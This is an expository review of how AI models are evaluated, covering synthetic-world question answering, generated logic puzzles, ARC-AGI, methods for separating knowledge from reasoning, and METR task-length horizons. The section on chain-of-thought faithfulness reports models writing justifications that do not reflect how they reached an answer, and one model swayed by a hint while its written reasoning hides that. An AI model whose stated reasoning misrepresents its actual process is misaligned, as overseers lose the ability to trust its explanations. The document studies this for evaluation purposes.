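Without documents, models scored about 20 on the real questions and almost zero on the fictional ones. The fictional questions therefore work as intended, since models cannot answer them from memory. The gap of about 20 comes from real questions the models could answer from memory.

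A single search widened the advantage, raising scores by more in the real world than in the fictional one. Part of the reason is that the search system, which itself relied on a language model, found the right documents less often in the fictional world. Letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap, mainly because it improved the search results. A gap that remains with search can therefore reflect the search system as well as how the answering model uses its knowledge.

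Gu and colleagues also tested the models without search, giving each one ten documents that included all the ones it needed plus distractors. Here the gap disappeared, and some models did better in the fictional world, perhaps because facts they remembered about the real one interfered. The fictional-world score in this setting is the closest SynthWorlds comes to measuring reasoning alone, although it also depends on careful reading.

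In navigation, the gap remained even when models could read every page they visited. Models could use what they already knew as a shortcut. One model on its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In the real world, GPT-5-mini brought in at least one such outside name in 48 per cent of its steps when it had only links, and in 35 per cent when it had page text. A model that knows geography would therefore score higher on a test with real names, even though that knowledge does not make it better at planning a route through links.

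### Generating problems from a rule

A generator can produce as many new problems as an evaluator wants, all governed by one rule, and make them larger as models improve. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a program that puts people in a line and describes the line by comparing neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob". The program shuffles the comparisons and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The number of people doubles repeatedly, from 4 to 1,024. The prompt includes every comparison, so solving the problem requires no outside facts beyond the meaning of the words.

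The program also generates a second version of each problem by reversing some of the comparisons, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffling everything again. The answer stays the same. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right (R), both wrong (D), or only one right (U). The model's average accuracy is R + U/2.

For GPT-4.1 with 1,024 people, R was 56.8 per cent and U was 32.7 per cent, so average accuracy (R plus half of U) was about 73 per cent. On nearly a third of the pairs, whether the model was right depended on the wording. Accuracy alone can hide this. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70 per cent on the original versions and 72 per cent on the reworded ones, but it got exactly one version right in 592 of 1,800 pairs. The two scores were close because the errors in the two directions almost cancelled out.

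Changing the vocabulary had an even larger effect. The researchers took the same problems and replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". Accuracy on the original versions, averaged over all sizes, was:

| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 70.5% |
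| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 64.2% |

Qwen3.5-27B moved from third place to first, and GPT-4.1 fell from second to fourth. Two benchmarks that each used only one of these word pairs would have ranked the models' reasoning differently. GPT-4.1 fell in large part because it tended to answer "yes". It did so on 78 per cent of the left/right problems, although "yes" was correct on only half of them. On the reworded left/right problems, GPT-5 came first again, with 90.0 per cent.

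These models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Turning it on at high effort raised GPT-5.4's score on the original front/behind problems from 77.1 to 99.9 per cent. On problems with 2,048 people, its high-effort score was 94 per cent for the original versions but 65 per cent for the reworded ones. The program used a different pattern of rewording at that size, so problem length may not be the only cause.

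A model can sometimes solve a larger problem without a longer chain of reasoning. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If Amy is one of them and her comparison puts her in front of Bob, she must be first in line, and the model can ignore everyone else. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Their results show how reliably models apply a simple rule as the text gets longer and the wording changes, but not how many steps they can reason through. In a second family of problems, built from if-then rules about made-up words, all eight models tested scored within four points of chance when there were 32 rules. But the larger sets also contained more irrelevant rules, so they do not isolate the effect of additional reasoning steps either.

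New items protect against memorised answers but not against practice on the same kind of problem. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems that used relation words other than front/behind. After supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers, it scored 100 per cent with the words it had practised, but its accuracy on front/behind stayed at around 55 per cent, close to guessing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers, raised front/behind accuracy to 81.2 per cent. A perfect score on freshly generated items may therefore reflect training on the generator's vocabulary, so evaluators need to test with words the model has not practised.

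### Does unfamiliar text make these tests harder to read?

The main objection to supplied documents and invented names is that they make the test harder to read. A model has seen "Geoffrey Hinton" thousands of times and "Caleb Ardent" never, so it may lose track of the invented name even if it reasons well. If so, scores in the fictional world would understate its reasoning ability, and the knowledge advantage gap would partly measure familiarity with names.

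Gu and colleagues designed SynthWorlds with this in mind. Invented names for people and rivers sound like names of people and rivers, and related names still match. If the invented names made the text harder to follow, models given all the necessary documents should have scored lower in the fictional world, but their scores were equal or higher. This is convincing evidence against that concern for question answering. Navigation had no equivalent control, so reading difficulty could explain some of the gap there.

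The reply also covers only names, which seem safe to replace. Replacing the words that carry the logic can change the task. Jiang and Zhai tried invented relation words in their ordering problems, and Qwen3.5-27B handled "more zorbic than" about as well as ordinary comparisons such as "taller than". But with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", accuracy on the reworded problems was only 54.6 per cent, even though the prompt explained that one was the reverse of the other. This is probably because "more" and "less" already indicate how to reverse a comparison, and "vorpward" has no such familiar opposite.

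The objection is correct for documents. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, models lost an average of 12.5 points when they had to read relevant papers instead of a list of concepts, and another 11.7 when distractors were present. The benchmark measures this difficulty separately. An evaluator who wants to compare reasoning should use the scores from the concept list, which involve no papers, although the list gives away some of the solution.

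### Puzzles that need few facts

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet, avoids most of these reading problems because it uses no text. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, every shape might fall to the bottom of the grid. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, but the solver needs only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the concepts of objects and number.

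Programs with almost no knowledge of the world provide some evidence that the puzzles need few facts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small neural network trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles in the first version, so at least that many require no knowledge from outside the puzzles. It scored only 7 per cent on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reached 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that has no neural network and searches for rules built from simple visual concepts. These results are weaker evidence about the remaining puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which might need broader knowledge or just better reasoning.

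The annual ARC Prize contest requires systems to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed to unlock the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, earned that score on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so the system could not have memorised the answers.

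A contest score, however, measures a whole system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program to transform the grids, and a later step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices. Even when the test puzzles are hidden, developers can also practise on public ones of the same type. Because every puzzle has its own rule, practice should help less than it did in the ordering problems, but it could still improve a model's performance on grid puzzles more than its general reasoning. Analyses of scores across many benchmarks have also found an axis specific to abstract puzzles.

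ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test released in March 2026, puts the solver in a simple turn-based game without explaining the controls, the rules or the goal. The solver has to gather evidence by exploring, work out how the game works and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" because they provide all the evidence at the start.

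ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. A solver that finds the answer after hundreds of random moves has learned less from each move than one that works out the rules quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

Leading models started near zero on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent. At its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz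 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

These near-perfect scores depend on the harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

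The model was the same in both harnesses, so a low score in the standard one may mean that the model lost track of what it had already worked out. Keeping track over a long series of actions is part of autonomy, so ARC-AGI-3 holds knowledge nearly fixed but tests reasoning and autonomy together. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as an equal test for models from different companies, and it now reports both scores. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human players could remember their earlier thoughts.

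## Telling knowledge from reasoning in a single answer

SynthWorlds and the tests that supply concepts separate knowledge from reasoning by changing what the model is given. Other researchers keep the task unchanged and try to estimate how much knowledge and reasoning each contributed to the answer. This lets them reuse existing benchmarks, but they have to decide which parts of a model's behaviour count as knowledge and which as reasoning.

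### Answering before and after thinking

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with only a single letter, and in the other, it wrote out its thinking before choosing. They treat accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy after thinking as a measure of reasoning.

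That change is a net figure, because thinking corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If A is the immediate accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that become right, and s is the share of right answers that become wrong, then:

gain = (1 − A)c − As

Qwen 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, got 67.8 per cent of the questions in MMLU right immediately. Thinking corrected 36.5 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 11.4 per cent of its right ones:

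gain = 0.322 × 0.365 − 0.678 × 0.114 ≈ 0.04

The gain was only 4 points, although nearly a fifth of all the answers had switched between right and wrong.

The effect of thinking varied widely by subject. Averaged over the 15 models, it raised scores by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered them by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in 16 models. Prompting for written steps raised the average score on reasoning-centric benchmarks for 14 of them, but on knowledge-centric benchmarks for only nine.

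Model size mattered too. These are the MMLU results for two families of models, in per cent:

| Model | Immediate accuracy | Accuracy after thinking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
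| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |

Larger models changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but were only slightly better at correcting wrong answers. Some of the corrections were probably luck. A model that ignored its first answer and guessed at random among four options would correct 25 per cent of its mistakes, not much less than the smallest models did.

Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning. Between Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 32B, immediate accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from thinking rose by about 5. But a model that gets more questions right immediately has fewer mistakes left to correct. Thinking added 5.4 points for LLaMA 8B and 1.3 for LLaMA 70B, even though the larger model corrected nearly the same share of its mistakes and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. If LLaMA 70B had kept these two rates but started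 from LLaMA 8B's immediate accuracy, it would have gained about 11 points. The two rates are therefore more informative than the gain, although they also depend on how hard the remaining questions are.

### Scoring each written step

In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025), a team from UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University used GPT-4o to split each model response into the steps between the question and the answer, then gave the response two scores.

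The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that are factually correct. To check each step, GPT-4o picks out the medical claim, turns it into a query, retrieves the relevant passage from medical textbooks, and judges whether the claim and the passage agree.

Information Gain measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. The team gave the question and the steps so far to a separate model, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They converted this probability into perplexity, which for an answer of one token is 1 divided by the probability. If PPL₀ is the perplexity before any steps and PPLᵢ is the perplexity after step i, the score for a response with t steps is the average drop:

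Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after one step and 0.8 after two, perplexity falls from 4 to 2 to 1.25, an average drop of 1.375 per step. The two scores can disagree about a step because a false claim may still make the right answer more likely, and a true one may be irrelevant.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on medical or mathematical problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training on worked solutions. They did not calculate a Knowledge Index for mathematics.

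| Training | Medical Knowledge Index | Medical Information Gain | Maths Information Gain | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.13 | 40.5% |
| Supervised | 63.4% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement | 60.2% | 0.42 | 0.15 | 61.7% |

The team concludes that supervised training adds knowledge but weakens reasoning, while reinforcement learning improves both. The formula for Information Gain gives reason to doubt the claim about supervised training. Its middle terms cancel, leaving (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/t, so the score depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end and the number of steps. In the example above, adding a third step that changed nothing would lower the score from 1.375 to about 0.92. The team acknowledges that supervised training made responses wordier, so Information Gain could have fallen even if the reasoning reduced uncertainty by just as much.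 In mathematics, Information Gain fell while accuracy rose by 11 points.

The team also compared both scores with accuracy on five medical benchmarks. On four of them, the knowledge score correlated more strongly with accuracy than the reasoning score did. The gap was widest on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, where the correlation was 0.897 for the Knowledge Index and 0.465 for Information Gain. On two other benchmarks, both correlations were above 0.9. These results fit the common view that medical questions depend heavily on facts, but they come from only a few versions of two closely related models, so one unusual model could change a correlation a great deal.

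The Knowledge Index also covers only the facts a model uses in its response, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of what it knows. Reinforcement learning raised the index by more than 10 points, although the team says that this kind of training introduces little new knowledge. They attribute the increase to the model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false claims.

### Testing the facts behind a problem

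Asking a model separately about the facts it needs is a more direct way to find out whether it has them. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, did this with 40 problems about patients and clinical trials. In one, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 milligrams of metformin twice a day. The model is given the statement that this treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. It has to decide whether the information about the patient and her treatment supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. According to the answer key, the information contradicts the statement.

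Each problem comes with two true-or-false statements as probes. Here, the true statement is that the dose is unsafe because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. The false one is that the dose is acceptable. A model that passes both probes but fails the problem seems to have the fact without using it.

The researchers tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They ran each item ten times. Averaging the results for all the models and both kinds of prompt gives:

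| Type of problem | Probe accuracy | Problem accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Did the treatment cause the outcome? | 93% | 46% |
| Do the drug, dose and patient fit together? | 96% | 5% |
| Does the evidence support the clinician's diagnosis? | 93% | 24% |
| How serious is the risk? | 86% | 9% |

Overall, the models got about 92 per cent of the probes right. Jullien and colleagues report 25 per cent accuracy on the problems, though the individual models' results average about 21 per cent. They conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it reliably.

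Part of this huge gap probably comes from the test. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the probes and 33 per cent on the problems, and the models scored below 33 per cent on the problems. Weak reasoning alone would not usually push scores below chance, which suggests that the models used the labels differently from the answer key. The paper defines two statements as contradictory only if they cannot both be true. Metformin might lower the woman's blood sugar even though it endangers her, so "neither" is a defensible answer. The key is also inconsistent. For problems about causes, the template gives "contradiction" when a trial has no comparison group, but the discussion praises a model for answering "neutral".

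The probes also contain some of the reasoning that the problems require. The metformin probe names the danger and links it to the kidney disease, so the model only has to recognise a correct argument. In the problem, it has to notice that the kidney disease matters. Some of the gap may therefore be a failure to recall a relevant fact without a cue, like the failures that Calderon and colleagues found in tests of stored facts. The comparison would be fairer if the probes asked only about the fact and the problems used the same true-or-false format. Jullien and colleagues call their results indicative because there are only ten problems of each type.

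### Looking inside the model

The methods above all rely on what a model writes. Wang and colleagues also examined what happens inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. To update a token's list, the model draws on earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. This weighting is called attention. The researchers recorded these numbers while unmodified models read and answered questions.

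Their clearest result came from probes of a different kind from the clinical ones. These were simple classifiers that they trained to predict the correct option from the numbers in one layer, before the model had written anything. If a classifier succeeds, information about the answer is already there in an easily readable form. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier beat the strategy of always choosing the most common option by the following margins:

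- SciQ (science facts): 69 points
- BioMixQA (biomedical facts): 22 points
- LogiQA (logic): 18 points
- MathQA (mathematics): 11 points

In two other models, the classifiers barely beat that strategy on logic and mathematics. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the instructions for the two kinds of task. This fits the idea that a model often has the answer to a factual question before it starts writing, but still has to work out the answer to a reasoning question. However, a simple classifier can miss information that is present in a more complex form, and in Qwen2.5-7B the results for biomedical facts and logic differ by only four points.

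Two other signals did not separate knowledge from reasoning. The first was the share of numbers in a layer that were close to zero. It varied considerably among the 24 benchmarks, but did not differ significantly between knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric ones. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, much of the variation disappeared and the order of the benchmarks changed, but the two groups still did not differ significantly. The second signal was how widely the model spread its attention. This fluctuated more during wrong answers than right ones in science, mathematics and logic, so it may help detect errors, but it does not show which capability failed.

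Yang and colleagues had made the stronger claim that models retrieve knowledge in their lower layers and reason in their higher ones. They compared the internal states of two models when answering immediately and when thinking, and found that the lower layers were similar in both cases while the higher ones differed. But the higher layers might differ only because the model was about to write a single letter in one case and a long explanation in the other.

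Wang and colleagues are more careful, cautioning that earlier evidence of partly specialised layers does not imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning. They describe their own results as associations, because they did not alter any part of a model to see whether its answers changed. Differences in question wording or in the design of the wrong options could also explain some of their results.

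### Reasoning without written steps

Comparing immediate and considered answers works only if an immediate answer involves no reasoning. Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that it can. On elementary mathematics questions, immediate answers were correct 28 per cent of the time for LLaMA 1B, 41 per cent for the 3B model, 47 per cent for the 8B model and 78 per cent for the 70B model. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, but the largest model is unlikely to have simply memorised so many more of the answers. It was probably doing some of the calculations internally before it produced a letter, which the method counts as knowledge.

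Immediate accuracy can also change without any change in knowledge. The researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics questions with an added sentence suggesting that a wrong option was correct. The model's immediate accuracy fell from 39 to 8 per cent, and its accuracy with thinking fell from 62 to 40 per cent. Its stored facts were the same throughout, so the drop in immediate accuracy reflects how easily the suggestion misled it.

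Thinking also helps models recall simple facts, which creates an error in the other direction. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. The method would count this improvement as reasoning, along with the gains that Gekhman and colleagues produced with meaningless filler.

The gain from thinking can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of reasoning. It is more useful for comparing subjects, because the 22-point difference between mathematics and political science is hard to explain by better recall alone.

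### Whether written steps reflect the computation

Scoring written steps raises another problem, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the written steps determine the answer.
- **Completeness:** the steps capture everything in the prompt that affects the answer.
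- **Necessity:** changing the steps changes the answer.

A model that settles on an answer immediately and then writes a convincing justification can meet the first requirement but fail the third, so a faithfulness score depends on which requirement the evaluator tests.

Other definitions lead to other tests. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's stated reason for a decision. If the stated reason for rejecting a job applicant is the lack of a degree, the evaluator adds a degree to the application and checks whether the decision changes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the written steps with the model's internal states, because the text may omit or distort information that influenced the answer.

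In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a reasoning step shows how much the step affected the answer. They took mathematical solutions by small Qwen3 models, stopped after each step, and had the same model finish the solution 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check. One of these steps had no effect, but in the other the model found a sign error, which raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

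Such steps were rare, about 2 per cent of the total in the smallest model's ordinary solutions. Language models were poor at identifying them by reading. The researchers then trained models to find them and checked the 0.5 per cent of steps that each model ranked as most important. In solutions with wrong answers, 55 to 60 per cent of these steps were consequential, close to the 61 or 62 per cent achievable given measurement noise. In solutions with right answers, only 8 to 16 per cent were, although 72 per cent was achievable.

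The other steps may still have been useful. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and have no measured effect. If a model would almost always calculate a subtotal correctly, writing it down does not change the chance of success, even though the answer depends on that subtotal.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's written reasoning can have little effect on its answer. The researchers gave a model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and asked for its verdict. The model judged that the writer was not in the wrong 37 per cent of the time without a hint, and 95 per cent of the time when a hint said so. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the hint, but the share of responses in which at least one step substantially changed the likely verdict fell from 58 to 15 per cent.

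Despite these findings, the Knowledge Index remains a reasonable measure of a response's factual accuracy, because a judge can check from the text whether a medical claim is true. It does not show whether the answer depended on those facts. Information Gain measures how a step changes the probability of the answer in a separate model, so a step that helps that model may have made no difference to the one that wrote it.

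Written steps are probably most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without them. In the mathematical tests, solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, but solutions to easier problems did so less often. Medical questions may be a poor place to look for such steps, because thinking improved accuracy in biology and medicine by an average of only half a point in the MMLU results from Yang and colleagues.

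## Testing autonomy by the length of task a model can finish

A single question can test knowledge or reasoning, but testing autonomy requires a longer task. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

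METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Agents, which are models running in a harness, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure how much freedom an operator gives the model to act.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

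The first step is to collect tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

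Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

Next, Kwa and colleagues measured how long the tasks take people, using more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

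They then ran each model about eight times on every task, in a harness that let it use tools, and marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a numerical score, success meant reaching a threshold based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 0.5), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from four hours to eight.

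Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and β = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and a 16-hour task is two doublings longer:

- One hour: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 2)) ≈ 0.77
- 16 hours: 1 / (1 + exp(0.6 × 2)) ≈ 0.23

For an 80 per cent chance of success, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. Real models showed a similar gap in the data from Kwa and colleagues, with 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons.

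A 50 per cent success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The shortest tasks test little autonomy. Kwa and colleagues describe their tasks of under a minute as measures of professional knowledge, and recognising a shell script, for example, takes no planning or persistence. Long tasks take persistence, but they also tend to need more knowledge and harder reasoning, so an improvement in any of the three capabilities can lengthen a model's horizon.

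### Results up to early 2026

In the original study, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this growth rate than in any one model's horizon. If their tasks happened to be easy for AI, they would overestimate every model's horizon, but the growth rate would change much less.

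METR (2026) later expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved to different evaluation software, which had only a small effect. The new horizons for 14 models generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Using the new set, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

However, doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes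 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### When models outgrow the longest tasks

To estimate a horizon precisely, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set had few very long tasks, and METR had more often guessed than measured how long those tasks take people.

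An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. If the estimate depended on those five alone, each would account for 20 percentage points of the success rate. With β = 0.6, increasing the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50 to 70 per cent would raise the horizon from 16 hours to about 43.

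Statistical choices also matter more when models pass most of the tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older models.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

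METR needed harder tasks, so its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the latest horizons are based on less reliable timings than the original ones.

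### How reliability alone lengthens the horizon

A model's horizon can grow without any increase in its knowledge. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model has the same probability p of getting each one right, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. This equals one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p:

- 99 per cent success per step: about 69 steps
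- 99.9 per cent success per step: about 693 steps

If a model's error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it can finish a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's results. He suggests that an agent may have the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount, the half-life. With a half-life of four hours, an agent would complete 50 per cent of four-hour tasks, 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of 16-hour tasks. METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives 23 per cent for the 16-hour tasks.

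The half-life model is a useful first approximation, but real results differ from it in two ways. It predicts that an 80 per cent horizon will be about three times shorter than a 50 per cent horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. METR usually runs each task six times, and if every run near the horizon had a 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of those tasks. Some tasks seem to contain a step that a particular model can almost never do, perhaps because it lacks a fact or can't solve one part of the problem.

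Steps also stop being independent when an agent notices and repairs its errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them. Only 1 step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so the agent again has even odds of finishing a task of about 693 steps. Error correction can therefore extend the horizon as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate per step.

Failed runs suggest that models have improved at this. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

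An agent cannot repair every error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. It could change the account name back, but the recipient might already have read the message.

The same paper explains that the number of steps in a run is a poor measure of task length because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. An evaluator who counted the agent's steps would credit a clumsy agent with a longer task. The time a human needs for the task avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many attempts the agent makes.

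### Other tests of long work

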